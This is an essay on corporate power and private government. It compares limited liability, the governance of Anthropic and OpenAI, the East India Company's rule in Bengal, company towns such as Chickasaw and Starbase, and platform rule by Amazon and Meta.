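Suppose a leak from the chemical works does 1,000 worth of harm to people living downstream. They sue the firm and win, but it has only 100, so they recover at most 100 and bear at least 900 of the loss themselves. They recover less if a bank with a mortgage on the works collects first. Each investor loses only a stake of 10.

Limited liability also makes the leak more likely. Say the works earns 10 a year and has a 5 per cent chance each year of a leak, which would do 1,000 of harm and wipe out both that year's profit and the investors' stake of 100. The investors can expect to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 a year, so they keep the works running. If they had to pay for all the harm, they could expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and they would shut it. The works is worth running until the yearly chance of a leak reaches about 9 per cent under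 limited liability, compared with about 1 per cent under full liability.

Safety rules and compulsory insurance can narrow this gap, and victims can still sue managers who were personally at fault. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay for such injuries in proportion to their holdings, but legislatures have shown little interest. Under that proposal, Ruth would pay another 90.

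A frontier AI company is far richer than the chemical works, but it might also do far more harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. The company then raised roughly $92 billion, before fees, by selling new shares to the public in November (Anthropic, 2026). If a catastrophe killed a million people and courts awarded $1 million for each death, the company would owe $1 trillion, and the two sums together would cover less than a quarter of it. The victims might also have to compete with the company's suppliers for that money, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion.

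The firm's legal form leaves the people downstream worse off, but that does not make the firm their ruler. If anyone has exercised authority over them, it is the legislature, which decided that investors need not pay.

### Which public granted the charter

People who live near the works may have elected the legislature that granted limited liability, but it also affects foreigners, who had no vote. Courts usually recognise corporations from other countries and use the law of the place where a company was incorporated to decide whether its shareholders have to pay. The same protection covers a parent company that owns shares in a foreign subsidiary, as Union Carbide insisted after the gas leak at Bhopal.

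Anthropic's charter comes from Delaware, a state of about a million people. Neither a voter in San Francisco nor a schoolteacher in Malawi belongs to the public that granted it, although the voter helps elect Congress, which can override Delaware law.

In the original version of Ciepley's theory, a company owes its special duties to the public that gave it its powers. The schoolteacher gave Anthropic none of its powers, so she has no claim to those duties under the theory. The theory could even work against her, because a state may charter a company to enrich its own people at the expense of foreigners.

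A defender of the theory could point out that a legislature can pass on only the authority it has, and Delaware has none over people in Malawi. So if Anthropic did rule the schoolteacher, its charter could not make that rule legitimate. But this doesn't help settle whether Anthropic does rule her.

She has a stronger claim under the version that survives Singer's objection. She would bear an uncompensated loss just as a Delaware resident would, so she is equally entitled to a justification for the rule that leaves her with it. She could reasonably ask that the company carry insurance, or that Delaware make the company's investors pay more. But her complaint is that she was endangered without adequate redress, and she could make the same complaint against a reckless foreign billionaire who had no charter, if he had also put his money out of reach.

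### What Anthropic's charter promises

A charter can also name people outside the granting state as those the corporation should benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

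The schoolteacher could fairly say that Anthropic's conduct materially affects her, but under Delaware's statute directors owe no duty to anyone on account of such an interest. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved. At a listed company, those suing must hold, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for its public offering, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Stockholders who meet the threshold would still struggle to win, because the statute protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

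So the law requires the directors to consider her interests but gives her no way to enforce that requirement. It may still affect their decisions, because it lets them give up profit for safety with less fear that stockholders will sue. This is probably its main value to outsiders.

The public that granted the charter has no vote on whether Anthropic keeps this purpose. Under Delaware's default rules, a company can drop its public benefit status if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it.

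### Who controls Anthropic

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock in the filing. Only Class A stock is for sale, and it carries one vote per share. Some of Anthropic's business partners hold Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no votes, and employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

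Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a five-member body whose power to choose directors would grow over time. According to the 2026 filing, the Trust can now generally elect and remove a majority of the board. In an announcement about the economist Ben Bernanke, Anthropic called the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

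The seven founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company they formed. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors, so the public cannot outvote the founders on these matters however many Class A shares it buys. Lichtenberg reports that this control ends if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, so the Trust's independence may depend on how the founders and employees get along.

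Neither the Trust's shares nor the founders' share carries any right to Anthropic's profits. This counts against the idea that a board governs on behalf of the business's owners, and it fits Ciepley's view that a board's authority has another source. A contract theorist would answer that the investors agreed to these terms when they bought the stock. That explains why the investors have little to complain about, but it doesn't apply to people who bought no stock.

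Each of these bodies has legal duties, but none of them owes the schoolteacher anything she could enforce. The directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. The founders' company can mostly vote as it likes, although Delaware law restrains controlling stockholders from enriching themselves unfairly at the others' expense. The trustees must serve a purpose rather than named beneficiaries. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained that Anthropic could enforce the trust's terms, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Although the Trust exists for humanity's benefit, a member of the public cannot sue the trustees on that basis alone.

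### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI also runs its business through a public benefit corporation, but a charity controls that corporation. In *Built to benefit everyone* (October 2025), OpenAI announced that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26 per cent of the company's equity. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Like Anthropic's Trust, it has this control through special voting rights rather than a majority of the shares.

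The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated conditions before OpenAI adopted this structure. One condition requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide questions of safety and security. At least formally, this gives them less freedom than Anthropic's directors have to consider stockholders' profits on those questions.

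OpenAI's company directors otherwise owe much the same duties as Anthropic's, and only stockholders can sue over how they balance the interests involved. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. If they neglect it, an attorney general can sue them, but members of the public generally cannot.

Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its charter sets no public benefit for its directors to weigh against profit. It also has no trust or foundation above it.

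Of these arrangements, OpenAI's comes closest to what Ciepley has in mind, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold the Foundation to its purpose. But they answer to the voters of their own states. If the schoolteacher wrote to either of them that OpenAI was neglecting humanity, neither would have any duty to act on her letter.

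## Companies that ruled territory and foreign peoples

The English East India Company was also created by charter, and it came to govern millions of Indians who had never owned its shares, worked for it or bought its goods. In *Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman call such companies company-states, meaning for-profit trading firms whose charters empowered them to wage war, make peace and govern. The Dutch had one too, and others operated in Africa, North America and the South Pacific. The English company is an especially useful case for this report because it ruled some outsiders and only affected others.

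### How a trading company came to govern Bengal

Elizabeth I's charter of 31 December 1600 gave the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly of English trade with the East Indies. It also let the Company make laws and punish offenders, as long as the laws did not conflict with England's. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, traces how later grants added to these powers. From 1661 the Company could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 it gained control of Bombay, which Charles II had received from Portugal in a dowry, and from 1677 it could mint money. In 1689 the directors told their Bombay council that revenue would "make us a nation in India". These dates support Stern's argument in *The Company-State* that the Company was a governing body well before it took Bengal.

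Some of its powers already reached outsiders in England. In 1682 a merchant named Thomas Sandys planned a voyage to the East without the Company's licence. The Company got the Admiralty to stop his ship on the Thames, then sued him and won, though the judges held that its authority over the trade came from the King. Sandys was in much the same position as the workers outside Hale's closed shop, since he had to obey the Company's rule or find another trade.

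The King could give the Company power over English merchants, but he had no authority over Bengal. The Company traded there with the Mughal emperor's permission and gained control by force. In 1756 the nawab, Bengal's ruler, attacked its fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757. In 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. According to Srivastava, it began taxing 10 million people, twice the population of England. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had twenty million subjects and an army of fifty thousand. The Company also ran courts, made treaties with Indian rulers and struck coins.

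The rains failed in 1769, and famine followed. The historian William Dalrymple, in a 2026 essay that DT Next reprinted, writes that the famine killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people and that the Company's negligence made it worse. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, thought at least a third had died. He told the Company's directors that it had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768 because its collectors had kept the total up by force. One method was to charge surviving villagers the tax owed by neighbours who had died or fled.

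The Company governed the villagers by taxing them, whereas a grain merchant who hoarded rice could have made the hunger worse without governing anyone. Officials punished villagers who did not pay, and nobody consulted the villagers about the rate or accounted to them for the money. Both of Anderson's conditions for private government therefore held, although many of these people had no connection with the Company except that it ruled them. This shows that a company can literally rule people who are not its members.

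The Company also harmed people it did not rule. According to Dalrymple, it was shipping Indian opium to China by the 1780s. If a father in Canton ruined his family by smoking this opium, the family suffered from the Company's business, but the Company had given them no orders and could not tax them. On Lukes's definition, the Company had power over both the family and the peasants who grew the poppies, though it ruled only the peasants.

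By 1772 the Company was out of money. Parliament lent it about £1.4 million and, in the Regulating Act of 1773, put a governor-general and a council over its Indian government. Parliament also resolved that the territory and powers the Company had acquired belonged by right to the state. The directors protested that the new law would destroy the Company's authority. Srivastava, who examined the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders, found that they had once defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" but now spoke only of rights.

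Hastings, the first governor-general, later argued that the Company's sovereignty over Benares rested on Mughal law and custom, not on any Act of Parliament. If he was right, a theory like Ciepley's, which derives a company's duties from its charter, would not cover the power that mattered most to the people the Company ruled.

### The merchant and the sovereign

In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that a trading company makes a bad ruler because its interests as a sovereign conflict with its interests as a merchant. A sovereign lives on taxes, which grow when the people produce more and sell it at good prices, so it has a reason to let in as many buyers as possible. A merchant has a reason to keep other buyers out, because it wants to buy cheaply and sell at high prices.

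Suppose a village weaves 100 pieces of cloth a year. In an open market the Company pays £1 for each piece and resells it in London for £2. It also takes a third of the villagers' earnings in tax. Leaving aside other costs, it makes 200 − 100 + 33 = £133. If it drives out rival buyers and pays only £0.60 a piece, it makes 200 − 60 + 20 = £160. But some weavers will then stop weaving, and if the village produces half as much the next year, the Company makes 100 − 30 + 10 = £80. Over two years it earns £240 by paying the lower price, compared with £267 if it leaves the market open.

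Smith thought that merchants would take the quick profit because they regarded ruling as a sideline to trade. Their employees in India had a stronger reason to take it, because they traded on their own account and planned to go home rich. Smith wrote that once an official had left with his fortune, he would not care if an earthquake swallowed the country. He had heard of officials who ordered a peasant to plough up a field of poppies and sow grain, supposedly to prevent a shortage but really to get a better price for opium they already held. At other times they ordered grain ploughed up to plant poppies. Smith also thought that nobody naturally defers to a council of merchants, so it could govern only by force, and its rule would be "military and despotical". He blamed the system and said that the Company's critics would probably have behaved no better in the officials' place.

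Smith convincingly explains why the Company governed badly, but he may have trusted the sovereign's interest too much. The Company took money from the famine's survivors by taxing them, not by buying their cloth, and a ruler who needs money this year can do as much damage as a merchant.

### Burke and the power held in trust

On 1 December 1783 Edmund Burke spoke in the House of Commons for Charles James Fox's India Bill, which would have put the East India Company's government in India under commissioners named by Parliament. Opponents said the bill violated the Company's chartered rights. Burke replied that Magna Carta limits power, whereas the Company's charter created a monopoly and gave some people power over others. He argued that the Company therefore could not defend its charter as though it protected natural rights.

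Burke conceded that the East India Company lawfully held its revenue of £7 million a year, its army of 60,000 men and its authority over 30 million people. But he argued that because people are naturally equal, political power over others must ultimately serve their benefit, as must any privilege that excludes them from something. In his view, whoever has such a power or privilege holds it in trust, must account for how they use it, and can lose it by straying far enough from its purpose. He said the Company should account to Parliament because the trust came from Parliament, which had sold the Company its authority but kept the duty to control it.

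Burke derived the East India Company's duty from its power over Indians, and he used its charter only to settle who should enforce that duty. Singer's objection to Ciepley, that a plumber also depends on the state, does not apply to Burke's argument because a plumber has no such power over anyone.

Under Burke's arrangement, Indians were to benefit from the trust but had no part in enforcing it, since they could not vote for Parliament or remove a governor. The trust could work only as well as Parliament enforced it, and Dalrymple reports that about 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned Company stock. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is similar in that humanity is meant to benefit from it but has no part in enforcing it.

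The Lords rejected Fox's bill after George III let them know he opposed it. Pitt's India Act of 1784 gave six commissioners partial control of the Company's government and forbade it to pursue "schemes of conquest", but the Company kept conquering territory. Burke led the prosecution of Hastings for misrule in a trial that began in 1788, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795. The Company stopped trading in 1833, which should have removed the conflict Smith described, but it continued to govern. The Crown took over its Indian government in 1858, after the uprising of 1857.

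This ended company rule, but Indians got no vote on who would replace the Company. Dalrymple notes that Britain went on exploiting India's economy much as before. The government of India was still private in Anderson's sense, because its subjects could not hold it accountable. The Company's history therefore doesn't show that a state can legitimately rule foreigners when a company can't, and Burke's argument would apply to both.

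It is less clear whether his argument covers people who receive no orders. His reference to privileges that shut others out would cover Sandys, whom the monopoly kept from trading, as well as the Company's subjects in Bengal. Anthropic does not command the schoolteacher in Malawi or keep her from doing anything she wants to do. The principle would cover her only if exposing her to danger counted as power set over her.

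### Company towns and private cities

Companies have also governed on a much smaller scale, in towns they own. Chickasaw, Alabama, belonged to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation, which owned its streets, sewers and houses and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. During the Second World War, Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, stood on a pavement there to hand out religious literature. Company notices forbade soliciting without written permission, and staff told her she would not get it. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespass.

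In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the more owners open their property to the public, the more the public's constitutional rights limit what they can do with it. Chickasaw looked and worked like any other town, and its residents needed free access to information as much as anyone else, so owning the pavement did not entitle the company to silence people there.

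Marsh did not work for the company, yet it gave her an order and the state punished her for disobeying. While she stood on that pavement, the company governed her in Hale's sense. But its control ended at the edge of town, and the Court has kept the decision narrow. In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), the Court refused to treat a shopping centre as a town, though a shopping centre is also private property open to the public.

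In May 2025, residents around SpaceX's launch site in south Texas voted 212 to 6 to incorporate as the city of Starbase. Nearly all the voters worked for the company or were related to someone who did, and the first mayor was a SpaceX executive. Unlike Chickasaw, Starbase is legally a municipality, so the Constitution binds it directly and a pamphleteer there would not need to rely on *Marsh*. SpaceX's influence over the city comes from employing most of its voters.

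The people with most reason to worry about Starbase live outside it. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) reports that documents promoting Starbase described a town that would appoint its own environmental regulators and protect SpaceX from lawsuits by non-residents. Local groups accuse SpaceX of polluting the water supply. The authorities also close a public beach beside the site for launches and some tests. In 2025 Texas legislators considered moving the power to order some of these closures from the county to the new city. Residents of Brownsville, the nearest large town, can vote in county elections but not in Starbase's.

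If the city closes the road to the beach and fines people who ignore the order, it governs the family from Brownsville while they are there. If waste from the site got into their drinking water, it would harm them, but like the leak from the chemical works, it would not be a form of rule. That would be so even if the law also stopped them from suing.

Other proposals would give companies more of the powers the East India Company had. In a charter city, a government lets an outside body write and administer the rules for a piece of land. Atal and colleagues describe a 2021 plan under which Nevada would have let a technology company that bought at least 78 square miles and invested $1 billion impose taxes and set up school districts and courts. The governor backed down after an outcry. The founder of Praxis, a company that wants to build a new kind of state, went to Greenland to try to buy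 it and found that Greenlanders "do not want to be bought". Colonial companies could use their armies when people refused to give up land, whereas today's technology owners can govern land they own only if a state lets them.

### How far AI companies resemble the East India Company

The political scientist Allison Stanger has done much to popularise the comparison between AI companies and the East India Company. In 2025 she warned of "unelected digital sovereigns", in the words of a Berkman Klein Center summary (2025). In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanger (2026) describes an "AI Raj" that is taking over public functions, as the Company did, and colonising humanity's accumulated knowledge. *The Invisible Charter*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues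 that AI companies are repeating the Company's path from trade to government in countries that cannot audit, copy or refuse their systems.

The powers that made the Company a government are mostly missing from AI companies.

| Feature | East India Company | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation | Collected Bengal's taxes from 1765 | None; charges its customers |
| Courts | Tried and punished people in its territory | None; can close users' accounts |
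| Army | 50,000 men in 1769, about 200,000 by 1803 | None; some sell models to armed forces |
| War and treaties | Fought Indian rulers and made peace with them | None; signs contracts with governments |
| Coinage | Could mint money from 1677 | None |
| Territory | Bombay, Bengal and later much of India | None; owns or rents offices and data centres |
| Legal monopoly | English trade with the East Indies | None; competes with other developers |

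Some writers instead compare companies with countries by size. Business Today's *‘Bigger than nations’* (2026) quotes Sridhar Vembu, an Indian software founder, as saying that big technology companies are bigger than most sovereign nations. Dalrymple compares the value of the chip maker Nvidia, over $5 trillion, with Germany's annual output, but the price of a whole company isn't equivalent to what a country produces in one year. Even a fair comparison would show only that the company was rich, and a rich company may have no subjects.

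The comparison is stronger on the distance between decision-makers and the people they affect. For much of the eighteenth century the Company ran its affairs from a London office with as few as 35 staff, and it answered to shareholders and Parliament while the people of Bengal had no say. The schoolteacher is about as far from anyone who can hold Anthropic to account. Technology companies also resemble the Company in trying to influence the legislature that is supposed to control them. The largest technology firms spent $36 million on lobbying the US government in the first half of 2025, according to Dalrymple. This lobbying is a serious problem for anyone who, like Burke, relies on the home legislature to protect foreigners. But AI companies also depend on states for electricity and chips, as *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out.

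Stanger's claim about knowledge describes taking from people, which is different from ruling them. If an AI company trained a model on lesson plans the schoolteacher had put online, it would have taken something from her, perhaps unfairly, without telling her to do anything. The East India Company both plundered and governed Bengal, but it could have plundered Bengal without governing it.

*The Invisible Charter* argues that reliance on AI systems gives their makers power to set norms and eventually deprives a country of its "cognitive sovereignty". The East India Company had power to make laws from the start and its own army a century before it taxed Bengal, so the idea that it moved from trade to government needs correcting. AI companies have neither lawmaking power nor armies, so they are not at an early stage of the same process.

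But reliance did help the Company to rule. In his 1783 speech, Burke described how it supported a weak prince with troops he could not do without. The prince fell into debt paying for them and signed over his taxes to the Company, until it controlled the country and he had only the title. In Bengal, Clive favoured keeping a nawab as a front, partly because European merchants might refuse to pay taxes that the Company collected openly. A villager might live under the Company's orders without ever meeting an Englishman, because those orders came through the nawab's officials.

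An AI company could in principle rule the schoolteacher in the same way. Suppose Malawi's ministries came to depend on one company's models to pay salaries and run schools, and the company threatened to cut them off unless they changed the curriculum. If they gave in, the schoolteacher would have to teach what the company wanted or risk her job, even if she never used its products. The company would then be ruling a non-member without needing an army. No AI company is known to have done this, and most governments could still turn to a competitor.

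By Smith's argument, the schoolteacher may be worse placed in one way than the Company's subjects. He thought a ruler who taxes people has at least some interest in their prosperity, even if merchants were too short-sighted to see it. Anthropic collects no tax in Malawi, so unless she or her neighbours become customers, it earns no more if they prosper.

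## Online platforms as rulers of those who depend on them

An online platform is a service on which people trade, talk or share things with one another, such as Amazon's marketplace, Facebook or Airbnb. Some people earn their living on a platform and others get most of their news there, and they have to follow the owner's rules to stay. Several theorists think that platforms can rule people through this reliance alone, even though their owners have no armies and collect no taxes. The East India Company, by contrast, had troops, and it turned a prince's reliance on them into rule over his subjects.

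### How Amazon governs its sellers

Amazon sells goods itself and lets other businesses sell on its site. *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how Amazon deals with these businesses, which account for more than half of its sales and mostly have five workers or fewer.

Amazon writes the rules for its sellers, and one of them is that no more than 1 per cent of a seller's orders may be "defective". An order counts as defective if the buyer leaves a rating of one or two stars, files a claim with Amazon, or asks a credit card company to reverse the payment. A business that ships 300 orders can therefore have at most three defective orders.

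Amazon also limits prices. Sellers officially set their own, but Amazon's software calculates a ceiling for each offer from current and past prices on Amazon and elsewhere. In a preliminary assessment, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, objected that the ceilings changed often and that sellers could not see how Amazon calculated them.

Software also detects most breaches. It flags accounts with too many defective orders or with suspicious reviews, and Amazon often freezes an account before hearing the seller's side.

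Amazon judges disputes involving its sellers. When a buyer asks for a refund, the seller gets an email and has three days to answer. If Amazon sides with the buyer, the seller has 30 days to appeal. A program first screens sellers' complaints about unfair feedback, and it once deleted a comment for containing the word "damn". A seller who wants a suspended account back must submit a plan for doing better. In some cases, such as those over alleged fake reviews, sellers do best by confessing, even if they are innocent.

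Amazon's mildest punishment is to make a seller hard to find. An offer above the price ceiling can drop down the search results and lose its place in the Buy Box, the prominent panel shoppers order from. If Amazon grants a refund, it takes the money from the seller's account, which is closer to damages than to a fine. Airbnb, by contrast, fines hosts who cancel bookings without a good reason. Amazon can also ban a product or close an account. A former employee who now helps sellers appeal told a reporter that some sellers face insolvency and may have to lay off a dozen people.

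This system can fail in the same ways as a court. One small firm sold a device on Amazon to help puppies sleep. Amazon removed the product after a rival accused the firm of infringing two patents. According to the firm's lawsuit, one patent dated from 1895 and the other covered a Japanese "combustion device". The firm had to go to a federal court and lost considerable sales in the meantime.

Sellers have also faced corruption. *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox 2026) describes the case of Jack Nekhala, who since 2014 had sold a band that holds bedsheets in place. Amazon removed him without fully explaining why, and a stranger then offered to restore his account for a price. The stranger knew things about the account that only an employee could have known. Some Amazon workers later went to jail over such schemes.

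Amazon seems to meet both of Anderson's conditions for private government. It gives sellers orders and punishes disobedience, and sellers have no vote on the rules and often cannot find out how Amazon applies them. Adam Smith's complaint about the East India Company also fits, because Amazon both runs the market and trades in it. Knox, a critic of Amazon, estimates that it takes around half of sellers' revenue. If Amazon earned only that share, it would want every seller to prosper, but it also sells its own goods and can gain when a competing seller fails.

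In February 2026 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited most of the price controls. It also ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million in gains, according to Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited*. The decision was not yet final when Jones Day published *German Competition Authority Fines Amazon for Allegedly Influencing Prices of Third-Party Sellers* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* defends the controls, arguing that without them shoppers may see worse offers in the most prominent places. Even if the controls do benefit shoppers, they are still rules that sellers have to obey.

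### Functional sovereignty

In an essay for the LPE Project, Frank Pasquale distinguishes Amazon from an ordinary company that drives hard bargains. A supermarket that squeezes its suppliers is a party to each bargain, but Amazon also sets the terms on which other people trade with one another and settles their disputes. Pasquale calls this functional sovereignty, meaning rule over an activity rather than a territory. Sellers in Texas and Turin, for example, follow much the same marketplace rules even though they live under different governments.

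Pasquale expects such companies to take over more of what governments do. Airbnb might regulate room rentals in place of city officials, and ratings on LinkedIn might replace the licences that states issue to some trades. Some cities have offered to help. When Amazon was choosing a site for a second headquarters, Chicago offered to let it keep $1.32 billion of its workers' income taxes. Stonecrest, in Georgia, offered 345 acres for a new town called Amazon, with the company's founder as a possible mayor.

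The judicial side of the theory comes from Rory Van Loo, whose *Corporation as Courthouse* (2016) pointed out that few consumer disputes reach arbitration, the private hearing that many contracts require instead of a lawsuit. Companies settle far more through departments such as Apple's customer service, which handle hundreds of millions a year. Someone who receives a broken kettle will probably get a refund sooner from Amazon than from a small claims court. But companies keep their procedures secret, and some consider things that a court would ignore, such as who the customer's friends are.

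Pasquale thinks the state's retreat has made these private courts more attractive. Arbitration clauses and limits on class actions leave customers with little hope of suing. A regular customer also has more influence with Amazon, which wants to keep her business, than with a shop she will use once. So it makes sense for her to take her complaint to Amazon, even though everyone who does this makes people more dependent on Amazon.

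Van Loo bases his remedy on the comparison with courts. Federal law already requires credit card companies to give notice and investigate when a customer disputes a charge, and he would impose similar duties on large platforms. He would also take away at least one of their powers to write the rules, enforce them and judge cases, so that no platform holds all three.

Rahman's *Artificial Sovereigns* bases the objection on domination, which means being subject to unchecked power. Anderson calls the absence of domination republican freedom. On this view, a seller has grounds for complaint even when Amazon treats her well. Rahman wants people to be able to contest this power through a voice in decisions, public regulation or more competition. He also suggests barring companies from selling their own products on marketplaces they run, which would directly address Smith's conflict of interest.

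### Governors, empires and a technopolar world

Other writers have extended the comparison with government from trade to speech and then to world politics. Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) uses interviews and internal documents to study how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter decide which posts to remove. The companies started with loose standards and gradually replaced them with detailed rules, which trained moderators applied. They revised the rules under pressure from governments, the press and campaigners. Klonick thinks this process is closer to a legal system than to a newspaper editor's choices.

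Her account adds the platform as a third party to the usual picture of censorship, in which a state silences a speaker. Platforms can protect speakers from the state, but they can also silence them. In July 2016 a woman streamed the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile on Facebook. The video disappeared, then returned a few hours later with a warning label, and Facebook blamed a technical glitch. She could hardly have reached so many people without Facebook, but she had no way to hold it to account for the hours the video was unavailable.

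Julie Cohen, a legal scholar at Georgetown, writes in a passage quoted by Van Loo that platforms' role in the international legal order "increasingly resembles that of sovereign states". Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. When Australia planned to make platforms pay for news, Facebook blocked news there for several days in February 2021, and the government amended its bill. This is certainly power over a government, but it can be explained without calling Facebook a sovereign, since a mining company can also get a law changed by threatening to close its mines.

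In *How to fight the tech aristocracy*, Lehdonvirta regards platforms as institutions as powerful as the state and run by despots. His book *Cloud Empires* (2022) explains how people who distrusted governments came to build something like one. The founders of the early online markets hoped that strangers could trade without a ruler, but strangers cheated each other, so the founders had to make rules and punish fraud. Amazon's history fits this account. The company used to tell buyers to contact the seller before filing a claim, and now it decides hundreds of millions of disputes a year. Lehdonvirta's history makes it hard to object to platform government as such, because users would be worse off with no rules, so the objection has to be about who makes them.

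Gowder, in *The Networked Leviathan*, is more worried about incompetence than despotism. He thinks companies often want to stop fraud and violence on their platforms but know too little about their users' lives to do it, and struggle to follow their own rules. He proposes that companies pay randomly chosen groups of ordinary people to help govern. These groups would see internal information, hear appeals, and propose or sometimes veto rule changes. Unusually, they would include people who do not use the platform. Gowder consulted for Facebook and helped design its Oversight Board, so he has firsthand knowledge of the problem but may also be generous about the company's motives.

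Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical powers with a form of sovereignty over digital space. He revised this in *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), which describes the power of companies and the power of states as fusing, on different terms in the United States and China. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, in the forum by Atal and colleagues, think that states are now conscripting technology companies into their rivalries. They point out that the US government reprimanded Apple for failing to move its supply chain to America. If they are right, these companies are not independent world powers. They may still govern their users, since a company that has to yield to a president can still have power over a seller who depends on its platform.

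### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has made the most serious attempt to give a platform something like an independent court. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, compared the idea to a supreme court before the Oversight Board began taking cases in 2020. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes their posts, and they can ask it to review other people's posts. The board applies Meta's rules, weighs the public interest, and publishes its reasons. Meta must obey its ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law.

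The Board used this power in May 2021, when it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. It upheld the suspension but objected that Meta's rules did not allow for an indefinite one. Meta then replaced it with a two-year suspension. Anderson's rule of law would give workers the same kind of protection against a ruler who invents a punishment after the offence.

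But the Board hears very few cases. According to its report for 2021, it had received more than a million appeals since opening, and it published 20 decisions that year. It can recommend changes to Meta's rules but cannot make them. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech and announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. The Board wrote that April that the company had acted hastily and departed from its regular procedure, but it could not reverse the changes.

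Gowder's chapter on the Board, *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint Up to a Point*, discusses Klonick's suggestion that the Board could be a convenient scapegoat. Gowder sees some good in this, because executives may find it easier to follow their own rules in an unpopular case if someone else takes the blame. He also accepts that the Board might protect executives from pressure they ought to feel. Other scholars suspect that companies regulate themselves to keep governments from doing so.

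Abiri (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, which is that court-like procedures can persuade people that a platform moderates fairly but do not explain why this company should have so much power over public debate. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense, so this is a claim about what people will accept, but it is at least as convincing as a claim about what is morally legitimate. An honest judge in the East India Company's Bengal would have spared some villagers great suffering, but would not have given the Company any right to be there.

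Meta could reply that its users, unlike the villagers, agreed to its terms. How much that agreement matters depends partly on what alternatives the users had.

### Leaving, and two legal objections

Nobody has to use a platform, and for many people this is a good answer to the claim that platforms rule them. A shopper who buys from Amazon twice a year can go elsewhere and lose almost nothing, so Amazon rules him about as much as the conductor rules the violinist in Kim's orchestra.

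This answer is much weaker for sellers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023, and its complaint quoted a seller who said, "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it" (UPI, 2023). Pasquale explains that shoppers go where the sellers are and sellers go where the shoppers are. A new marketplace might charge half as much and treat everyone better, but the first seller to move there would find no customers, even though all the sellers and shoppers might gain by moving together. Similarly, people stay on Facebook after they have tired of it because their friends are there.

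Staying on a platform is poor evidence that a user accepts its rules. The possibility that users will leave restrains platforms somewhat, and Klonick found that platforms work hard to give users what they want. But they respond to what most users want, which does little to protect someone whose opinions most users dislike.

Platforms also get much of their power from states. De Gregorio (2022), in *The Law of the Platforms*, distinguishes powers that states have delegated to platforms from powers that platforms exercise on their own account. When European law requires a search engine to decide whether to remove outdated results about a person, it delegates a public task. When a platform enforces its own terms of service, it acts for itself, but it can do so because democracies chose to leave it alone. American law, for instance, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users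 post. China's far tighter control of the internet shows that democracies could have chosen differently.

Amazon does not have final authority over prices in Germany if a German authority can strike down its ceilings, which is a good reason not to call platforms sovereign. Pasquale's term is therefore too strong. He describes government over an activity, and a body can govern without final authority, as a town council does.

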